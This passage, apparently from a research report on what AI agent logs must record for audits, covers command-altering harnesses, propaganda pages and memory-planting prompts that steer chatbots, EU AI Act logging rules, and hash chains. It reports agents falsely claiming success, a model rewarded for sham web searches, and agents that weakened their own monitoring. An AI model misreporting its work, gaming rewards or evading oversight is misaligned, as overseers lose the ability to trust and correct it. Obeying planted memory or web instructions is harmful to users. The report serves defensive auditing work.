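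In the replay, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 902 (12.0%) of the 7,491 calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text, usually by merging two backslashes into one. For example, a JSON settings file might need `C:\\temp`, because JSON uses two backslashes to represent one. If the tool merges them, the file contains `C:\temp`, and a program that reads it will interpret `\t` as a tab. The command that writes the file still succeeds, and the log still contains the correct text. Of the 663 calls that ran with merged backslashes, 535 (80.7%) produced no error.

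The 12.0% applies only to at-risk kinds of call. The replay showed changes in 1,199 of all 47,828 calls, or 2.5%. The rate also depends on the developer's work and computer. In sessions from two developers outside the company, only 7 of 657 at-risk calls changed. The researchers found no changes to Claude Code's calls on Linux, though some other harnesses altered commands there.

*QuoteBench* (2026) is evidence that the command path can cause failures on its own. It kept the models' commands fixed and changed one parser between the model and the program, and this changed how well the models appeared to perform.

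### How altered commands mislead auditors

Yang, Li and colleagues had people examine 102 failed calls and attribute each to the model, the path or another program that the command started. The people attributed 56 failures to the path. When Qwen2.5-72B, an older language model, judged the same calls from the traces alone, it attributed 97 to the model and none of those 56 to the path. The traces did not include what the program had received, so any judge would have had to guess, although a newer model might recognize some typical errors.

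Silent changes can also make a false report look true. In another experiment, 13 models had to commit a change with a message that contained quotation marks. All wrote a correct command, but the path altered it, and only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent reported success anyway. An auditor who compared one of those reports with the logged command would find the right message in both.

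Gurram measured how much changing a tool call's argument affects the final answer. After a model wrote its first tool call, the harness replaced one argument with another valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. This raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%, a total effect of 22 percentage points. In runs where every call executed without an error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, but these runs are less suitable for measuring the effect because they were selected by what happened after the change.

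Gurram's logs contained both the argument the model wrote and the one the harness executed. An auditor with only the model's version would see a question about London, a correct query for London and a wrong answer, and would naturally conclude that the model had misread or ignored the result.

### What a log must record to check a report

Auditors can use a log of executed calls to find claims that no call supports. They can confirm that the agent did what it reported only if the log also records the command as the final program received it. A record from an earlier point on the path is not enough, because one change to a command can hide another. On one path that Yang, Li and colleagues tested, two steps altered commands and together caused 69 failures. Repairing only the first step fixed 31 of them, and the other 38 remained until the researchers repaired both.

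The received command is enough to check a claim about an action, but most of the errors that users challenged were about outcomes, which can only be checked with further records.

| Claim in the report | What an auditor needs to check it |
|---|---|
| "I ran the tests" | The command that the test program received |
| "All tests pass" | The full test output and the version of the code tested |
| "I saved the change with this message" | The saved message |
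| "I didn't change the settings file" | The file before and after the run |
| "The fix is live" | The version running on the server |

Two cases from Yang, He and colleagues show that a command can succeed without confirming what the agent reports. One agent ran a code checker, kept only the output line with the number of files checked (236), and reported "All clean", although the checker can print that line even when it finds errors. Another agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version.

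The file comparison in the table is necessary because a script can change a file that isn't named in the command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accepted a claim that an agent had left a file alone if no logged call touched that file, so their check would miss such a change.

The command the program received also matters for counterfactual replay. If an auditor reruns a logged Windows command on Linux, the program may receive the text the model wrote instead of the altered version. The answer could then change even if the auditor changed nothing else, and the auditor might mistake the harness's effect for noise or for the effect of an edited document.

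## Planted web pages and stored memories that steer answers

A log can contain every page and instruction a model received but not identify who put them there. An ordinary-looking news page may belong to a propaganda network, and an instruction that appears under the user's name may have come from a company's website.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it. The sites have addresses such as NATO.news-pravda.com, and nothing in a search log would connect them to that company.

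Few people read these sites. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, while the network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for AI models, which might retrieve them in a search or be trained on them. They call this tactic "LLM grooming".

The best-known evidence is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to 10 chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

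The 33.6% figure, often quoted as a measure of Pravda's influence, is the share of responses that repeated a false claim, about 151 of 450. Only 56 responses linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Two of the chatbots do not cite sources, which could explain some of the missing links. But Pravda does not write its own stories, so a chatbot could also have found the same claim elsewhere. NewsGuard points out that chatbots could block every Pravda site and still pick up the claims from the original sources.

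### Why later studies got lower rates

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots a month after NewsGuard published its audit. The researchers put 13 questions to each chatbot, four times from the UK and four times from Switzerland. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put 15 broader questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages.

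| Study | Responses | Linked to Pravda | Repeated a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 12.4% | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Under 1% (two links) | Not measured |

Differences in how the questions were worded explain much of the gap. NewsGuard used prompts such as "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which wrongly assumes that Ukraine's president banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no. NewsGuard also counted a response as misinformation if it repeated the false claim and added only a warning to be cautious. In Maristany de las Casas's test, Russian state-attributed sources of all kinds appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions and 24% of responses to prompts that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

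The chatbots may also have changed after NewsGuard's report, which received a lot of attention. And definitions differ between studies. FDD (2026), a US think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of responses, but the leading sources it identified included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda.

In Alyukov and colleagues' test, citing Pravda and repeating its claims were fairly separate problems. Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim but never linked to Pravda. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 responses that linked to Pravda. Only four of those 34 responses used the link to support a false claim, though about a third of the others presented the Pravda articles as one side of "conflicting reports".

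### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think most Pravda links result from "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover. Their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links. All 34 links came from NewsGuard's questions or from five other questions about obscure details, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

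This is a reasonable argument against the idea that Pravda has changed models' answers in general, but it is less convincing about search. The researchers wrote the obscure questions to match particular Pravda stories, so a search engine would tend to find those stories whatever the network's purpose. A data void can explain why a planted page reaches the model, but someone still had to publish the page. The researchers accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material on many topics.

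Results in later tests also depend heavily on which claims the researchers chose. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, which NewsGuard had already fact-checked and then supplied. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

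The models did not always endorse the claims they repeated. When Mistral repeated one, it stated the claim as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. Claude opened more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral, but GDI judged that Claude's answers drew on fewer state-linked sites. An auditor who counted only the pages each model opened would have reversed that ranking.

### Whether planted pages change the answer

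Most of these studies counted links and false claims without rerunning the questions with the planted pages removed. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, but a story with little reliable coverage would also tend to bring up more state-aligned pages and be harder to debunk.

GDI came closer to a proper test by running Claude with and without a list of 191 blocked sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Ten of 34 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, but GDI considers 34 answers too few to show a difference. A test this small could easily miss a change of 20 percentage points, so it doesn't establish that the blocked pages had no influence.

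Variation between runs makes small tests even less reliable. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes.

Blocking the sites may also have made no clear difference because other pages repeated the same claims. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, describes a test by the think tank Demos in which five models cited material from one Russian influence operation through 437 different links. An auditor would have to remove all those pages together, but the log doesn't show which pages belong to the group.

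Republishing can hide the source even from an auditor with a good list of Russian sites. In Maristany de las Casas's test, ChatGPT cited an article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that a little-known Azerbaijani site had reposted. The article appeared in answers to questions in Italian, Spanish and German, each time under the Azerbaijani site's address. Wikipedia can also hide the source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, so a log might contain only a Wikipedia address for a claim that came from a Pravda site.

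### Planted pages in training data

If a model learned a planted claim in training, the search log would not contain the source. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for such claims in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

A model may not have learned from articles in the Common Crawl archive, because developers filter the data before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, excludes the Pravda network's sites. To test what a model had absorbed, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could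 not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

The test provided little evidence about Pravda itself, because most of Pravda's articles appeared after Llama's training data ends. It also used a model that had not been trained to hold conversations. A chatbot might have memorized an RT article without repeating the article's claims to users, so an auditor would still need to ask the chatbot about those claims with search turned off.

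### Preferences saved in an assistant's memory

Many assistants can save facts and preferences from one conversation and use them in later ones. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant favorable statements about themselves in these memories. They used website buttons labeled "Summarize with AI" that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.

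Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All the companies were real businesses, in industries including health, finance and law. Some had probably used ready-made tools advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Its example of a chief financial officer who commits millions to a cloud provider after a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical, and the provider is fictitious. Microsoft does demonstrate an assistant saving a made-up website as a trusted source. It also says that results varied between assistants and that, in several cases, previously reported behavior no longer occurred.

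Microsoft recommends that companies search their email and chat messages for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". The search can find a planted instruction before anyone asks a question that it might affect. But it covers no more than 30 days of raw data, and it would miss an instruction that used different words or came from a button on a website rather than a link in a message.

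### How the saved preference disappears from the log

Suppose an employee clicks one of these buttons in March and asks for advice in April:

1. In March, the assistant receives the company's prompt as though the employee had typed it. The trace for that conversation contains the instruction, but under the wrong author.
2. The assistant saves a note that the company is the best cloud provider for large businesses.
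3. In April, the employee starts a new conversation and asks which cloud providers to consider. The harness adds the saved note to the model's input.
4. The model searches for the company's name, reads several pages about it and recommends it, with citations.

If the April log records only the conversation and tool calls, it contains a neutral question, a series of real searches and a well-sourced answer. The only oddity is the company's name in the first query. But Amani and colleagues found that ordinary queries also contain words with no visible origin, and Chen and Koudas found that models often search for brands they remember from training, so an auditor would have no particular reason to suspect a planted memory.

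The log needs to include the text of every memory that reached the model, when the assistant saved it, and in which conversation, not just a record that the memory feature was on. The auditor could then go back to the March conversation and find the link. If the employee has since deleted the note, no one can repeat the April run properly without a saved copy.

Even with a complete log, a replay that reuses the saved April search results could miss the note's influence, because those results would still include several pages about the company. The auditor would have to let the model run new searches, with and without the note.

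Microsoft also suggests that users ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation might mention the saved note, but it is a self-report, and a model can justify the recommendation by citing pages it found instead. Microsoft's other suggestion, to read the saved memories in the assistant's settings, is better because the user can check the stored text directly.

### System prompts, paid placement and filtered results

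Editing the system prompt can produce the same gap. If a company adds an instruction on Monday to prefer certain sources, Tuesday's log may show different searches without showing why they changed. Recording an identifier for the prompt version would reveal the edit, but an auditor would need the prompt's text to test a particular instruction.

A log may not show that someone paid for a search result's position. Suppose a search provider sells the first position to a hotel chain. The harness accurately logs the chain's page as the first result, and the model recommends the hotel after reading it. Unless the provider labels the result as paid, it could look like any other result in the log.

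An auditor could compare the results with those the same engine returns for the same query when paid placement is turned off, though this probably requires the provider's cooperation. Another search engine would give a weaker comparison, because engines return different pages even without advertising. The auditor would then regenerate the answer from the results with and without paid placement, because a paid position might change what the model reads without changing what it recommends. A company can also pay a consultant to make its pages more attractive to AI search, for instance through the formatting changes that Selvam and Ghosh tested, and the search provider might not know about that payment.

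Filtering leaves even less to examine, because the log lists only the pages that passed the filter. When GDI blocked 191 sites, someone who saw only the remaining results could not have told a blocked site from one the search never found. GDI could tell them apart because it had run both the filtered and unfiltered versions.

A provider may have good reasons to filter, such as removing malware or following the law. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. But an auditor can't assume that a filter is in place because the law seems to call for one. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (September 2026) reported an investigation by Reporters Without Borders, which found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned outlets. A log could make filtering visible by including the version of the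 block list and the addresses it removed. A count of removed pages alone would show that filtering had happened, but not whether it favored one side.

### Rewarding models for searches and citations

Traces become less reliable as evidence if developers train models to produce traces that look good. OpenAI reported an accidental example in December 2025. A bug in the training of GPT-5.1 had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Because the tool calls were real, an auditor who only counted them would have credited the model with research, and reading their content would have been more revealing.

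The evidence on citations is less direct. Khan and Bhuyan found no clear improvement in citations when the reward depended mainly on correct answers, but they did not test rewarding the citations themselves.

A reward for citations could plausibly encourage post-rationalisation, although this is a prediction. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for each citation that supports its sentence. If it already knows Claude Shannon's birth date, it gets 1 point for answering from memory and 1.1 if it also finds a Wikipedia page to cite, even if the page had no influence on the answer. A flat reward for each search would be even easier to collect, because the search would not have to find anything useful.

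Developers could instead reward a search only if it makes the answer more accurate than it would have been without the results. That would require extra runs, and it would discourage a model from checking facts it happened to have right. The model might also learn to do worse without search, since that would make each search look more valuable. Using a fixed older copy of the model for the comparison would remove that incentive.

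Companies can also respond to public audits by changing only what the auditors measured. If a study ranks chatbots by how often they link to Pravda, a company could improve its ranking by showing fewer links, even if its model reads the same pages. No study cited here has caught a company doing this deliberately, but links can be missing for other reasons. GDI found that one of the two ways Claude searched the web left no citations, so researchers had to read Claude's answers to work out its sources.

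Audit questions can stop being a fair test once a company has seen them. After NPR gave Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing no longer showed summaries for those queries, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Anyone repeating the audit would need new questions to find out whether the products had improved more generally.

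## Legal and technical rules for logging

Many gaps in tool-call and retrieval logs come from companies' choices, such as leaving out search queries or encrypting the text of retrieved pages. The European Union's AI Act will restrict those choices for some systems, but its logging rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest and don't cover most chatbots.

### What the AI Act requires

The logging rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must include events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system. They must also support monitoring by the provider, which develops or sells the system, and by the deployer, which uses it.

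Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change that period. Six months may be too short to trace an influence that takes time to appear. If an assistant saved a planted note in March and used it in November, the company could lawfully have deleted the March log by then.

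The Act lists what a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, wrongly lists these items as the minimum for all high-risk systems. The Act has no equivalent list for other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools.

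Many of these duties would have applied from August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

- **December 2, 2027** for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
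- **August 2, 2028** for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The retention duties start on the same dates because the amended *Article 113* postpones that whole part of the Act. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Late technical standards were one reason for the amendment, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

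### Whether the wording covers searches, memories and reasoning

Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, search queries, retrieved pages, saved memories or reasoning text. A provider has to log them only if they count as events relevant to risk or monitoring.

Retrieved pages and memories fit the Act's definition of input data, which is "data provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" on the basis of which it produces an output. But Article 12 requires logs of input data only for biometric identification, and only when there is a match. The definition is also hard for an auditor to apply, because "on the basis of which", read literally, covers only data that influenced the output, and a log shows only which data the system received.

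Search queries and reasoning text are harder to classify because the model writes both. They could count as events, a term the Act does not define. The draft European logging standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, so a query, a memory read and a line of reasoning would all qualify. But the provider still chooses which events to log, based on the risks it has identified.

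The same draft interprets traceability under Article 12 quite narrowly. The logs must allow a regulator or the provider to verify that the system worked the same way as the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. Suppose a hiring assistant searches the web for an applicant's name, reads a false accusation and ranks the applicant last. A log with the software version, the time and the task could be enough to verify both points, even if it omitted the web page.

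If the provider had listed false web pages as a risk, it would have to log the search as a relevant event. So the duty depends largely on whether the provider foresaw the influence, and hidden influences are often unforeseen. The draft partly addresses this by requiring providers to keep reassessing which events to log.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a much broader reading of Article 12. It says that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This is a fair point about hiring, where a recruiter may accept the assistant's ranking without reading it or change it completely, and a log of tool calls would be the same in both cases. But the paper is arguing about what Article 12 should require, and the draft standard's definition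 of traceability does not go that far.

### Chatbots outside the rules

Answering questions about news, products or programming does not make a chatbot high-risk. The logging rules would therefore not cover Grok's searches for Musk's posts, a robot vacuum recommendation, or most of the coding sessions in which agents misreported their work.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The high-risk list includes, for example, systems intended to influence how people vote. A general chatbot that picks a candidate when a user asks would probably not qualify, even if its answers did influence votes.

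A company that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk task, such as screening job applicants, can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. It may then be unable to log the text of the pages the chatbot read, because the chatbot's maker does not disclose it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which may clarify some of these boundaries.

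### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart

Two unfinished technical standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, contains the technical specification, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects that specification to the AI Act (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). By June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, still lists both as under development.

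The European standard is scheduled for publication on May 30, 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. Companies don't have to follow it, but if the EU formally cites the finished standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the 2025 draft of the international standard, lists three possible sources of information to log: communication with users, communication between the system's components, and the use of "stored or external data". These could cover most of what an auditor would want, including tool calls, memories and retrieved pages. But the draft introduces the list with "can include", which in standards expresses a possibility and not a requirement, for which the word is "shall".

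The required log contents are mostly about failures. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. A log designed around failures could contain very little about a web page planted to influence the answer, because the model searches, reads the page and answers without any error.

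The draft's triggers for logging also include user requests, their outcomes and possible attacks. No trigger heading is specific to searches or tool calls. According to the introduction, the underlying difficulty is that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Many developers already log their AI systems, whether or not the law requires it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, gives them a common format for recording what their software does. Its conventions for generative AI specify names for details such as the model, the input messages and the tool calls. They also treat retrieval as a separate operation, according to a guide by the database company Greptime (2026).

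OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists these conventions as "Development", so they may still change. It also tells makers of existing logging tools not to switch to a newer version by default. Two logs that follow the conventions may therefore use different names for the same thing.

By default, the logs don't include the text of messages. An older version of the OpenTelemetry conventions says not to record user input or model output unless someone turns this on, because the text may be sensitive and long, and large amounts of it could slow down an application. The newer conventions keep this default, as the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry notes, and the event that can carry the full chat history is not available in every programming language.

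Leaving out the text is a sensible default for a developer who wants to know why an application is slow, but an auditor needs the text. A default log may show only that the application called a model at 9:30 and got an answer seven seconds later.

Even with message content turned on, Greptime's example can record only what the developer's own program sends and receives, because its one line of code adds logging to that program. If the search runs on the chatbot company's servers, the developer's log will lack whatever the company's response leaves out.

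### Access for outsiders

Outsiders who want these records can use several legal routes, which differ in who can use them and what they cover.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can provide | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any user, for their own data | Conversations, and sometimes queries and sources | System prompts, page text and other people's runs |
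| Researcher access under the Digital Services Act (DSA) | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Data about many users or about how a service works | Services the EU has not designated, and topics other than systemic risks |
| Log request under the AI Act | Regulators | Logs of high-risk systems | Most chatbots |

Requests for personal data are the easiest to use, because no one has to approve the research. Amani and colleagues built their collection of donated conversations this way. But the right to make these requests covers only personal data, and a company could argue that this excludes its system prompt or the text of a public web page.

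The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, could give researchers much more data. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem.

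Because X and Google Search are designated services, researchers have a reasonable case for requesting data about Grok's answers on X or AI answers in Google Search. Article 40 covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates it. Researchers might then ask for a sample of runs in which the model retrieved Pravda pages. This would be more useful than donated conversations because it would not depend on who chose to take part.

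Neither the GDPR nor Article 40 requires a company to rerun its model with a page removed. Researchers who obtained the logs would still need access to the same version of the model, or the company's cooperation, to measure the page's influence.

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions about them, such as a rejected job application. The explanation comes from the deployer and does not include the log.

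### A log entry sufficient for replay

Suppose an employee asks an assistant which cloud providers to consider, and the assistant has a saved note that recommends Company X. The entry below contains what an auditor would need to replay the answer. The values are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 7f3a, April 14, 2026. Query sent at 09:30:04 UTC, results received at 09:30:05, answer finished at 09:30:11 |
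| Model | Exact version, released April 2, and not just the product name |
| System prompt | Version 41, full text |
| Tool descriptions | Full text of the instructions for the search tool |
| User's message | "Which cloud providers should we consider?" |
| Memory read | "Company X is the best cloud provider for large businesses." Saved March 12 in conversation 5512 |
| Query the model wrote | "Company X cloud reviews large business" |
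| Call as executed | The query as the search service received it, with the location set to Germany and a limit of 10 results |
| Ranked results | Ten addresses in order, with the first marked as paid. Block list version 7 removed two others |
| Text the model read | 6,214 characters from the first, second and fifth results, stored in full with a hash |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 48213, and any limits on which tokens the model could choose |
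| Output | Full reasoning text, answer and citations |

A longer run needs one log entry for each model call and tool call, all with the same run number. The harness should also save the complete input exactly as assembled, because it may have shortened a page or reordered the documents, and an auditor who reassembled the pieces differently would be testing a different prompt.

If the log includes the text the model read, an auditor can delete or edit one page and regenerate the answer. If it includes the text of a memory note, they can remove the note and let the model search again. Recording the executed call helps catch changes made between the model and the program it calls, like those Yang, Li and colleagues found in Windows commands.

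The hash is a short string calculated from the text, and it lets an auditor check that the stored copy has not changed. Neither the hash nor the address can replace the copy, because nobody can recover a web page from its hash, and the page at that address may have changed since April.

Even a complete entry would not guarantee that the model would repeat its answer. Companies run many requests together on the same chips, which can introduce small differences in the calculations and change a token even with the same seed. The auditor would still need many runs with the note and many without it, all on the same version of the model. New searches would return current pages rather than those available in April.

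The entry also omits training data. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends giving each dataset a unique identifier so that engineers can trace a model back to its training data. An auditor could then identify which collection of web pages a developer had used, but not which page the model had learned from that Company X was reliable.

### Hash chains and missing entries

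A company that keeps its own logs could edit them after a complaint. Hash chaining can expose this. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns text of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string. In a chain, each hash is calculated from the new entry joined to the previous hash:

- h1 = hash(entry 1)
- h2 = hash(entry 2 + h1)
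- h3 = hash(entry 3 + h2)

Suppose entry 1 is the user's question, entry 2 is the memory about Company X, and entry 3 is the search. If someone later deletes the company's name from entry 2, the entry no longer matches its hash, h2. If they replace h2 with a new hash, h3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

Anyone who controls the whole log can quickly recalculate every hash after changing an entry, so the chain is useful only if someone else holds a recent hash. For example, the company could send its latest hash to a regulator or an independent archive every hour. If someone then edited an entry that the hash covered, the recalculated hash would not match the one the company sent. The same comparison would catch someone who cut off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

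Hash chaining cannot reveal events that were never logged. If the harness adds the memory to the model's input but never writes an entry for it, the search becomes entry 2. The hashes all still match because they are calculated only from the entries that exist. A false entry also causes no mismatch unless someone changes it later.

Finding a missing log entry requires a second record kept by someone else. For example, a search company's log might contain five queries from a run for which the harness recorded four. Token counts can also help, because if the model's provider billed for 9,000 input tokens and the logged text amounts to only 7,800, the model received something that isn't in the log. Convovo found the unexplained tokens in its requests to Grok this way. A memory that the harness adds is especially hard to check if the same company runs the harness and the model, because that company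 controls both records.

An agent may also cause missing entries itself. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them. A coding agent that can run any command on the computer that stores its log could edit the log like any other file. One way to prevent this is to have the harness send each entry to a separate service that accepts new entries but does not let the agent change old ones or turn off the recording.

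### Privacy, security and cost

The log entry most useful to an auditor would also do the most harm if it leaked. It contains the user's questions, their saved memories and the full text of everything the assistant opened, which could include private emails or medical records. If the assistant is a coding agent, the commands it ran may contain passwords.

Removing personal details before storing the log makes a leak less harmful, but it can also remove the detail an auditor is looking for. If a hiring tool's log replaces every name with "[NAME]", an auditor can no longer replay the original run or test whether the applicant's name affected it. Removing a thyroid patient's sex from a log would cause a similar problem. It would be safer to encrypt the original text, have a different team or organization hold the key, and give most staff a version without the personal details.

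A hash chain can also conflict with a person's right to have their data deleted. If the chain hashes the user's words directly, deleting them makes that entry impossible to verify. The harness can avoid this by storing the words separately and putting only their hash in the chain. It should add a random string to the words before hashing them, or someone could guess a short message, such as a name, and check the guess against the hash. The company can later delete the words and the random string without breaking the chain. The log would still show that a message had existed, but no one could replay the run.

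Cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. ChatGPT retrieved about 28 pages per answer in the donated conversations. If each page contained 20 kilobytes of text, a service with a million such answers a day would store about 560 gigabytes a day, or 102,000 gigabytes over six months. Storing that much would cost about $5,100 a month at an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte per month. Many users retrieve the same pages, so storing each page once would reduce the total. Backups, security, staff and commercial monitoring software could cost far more than storage, and a small company might struggle to afford them.

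Companies could save money and reduce the privacy risk by keeping full logs for only a sample of runs. A sample is enough to estimate how often a model cites Pravda, but not to investigate complaints, because a 1% sample would include the full log for only about one in 100 complaints. A better compromise might be to keep every full log for a short time, then delete the text unless someone has complained, and keep only the times, versions and hashes.

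How long to keep the logged text depends on how quickly people notice the harm. Someone who buys a bad vacuum cleaner will probably know within weeks, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that an assistant read a false accusation. The draft European standard makes a similar distinction. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, even if that takes longer than six months.
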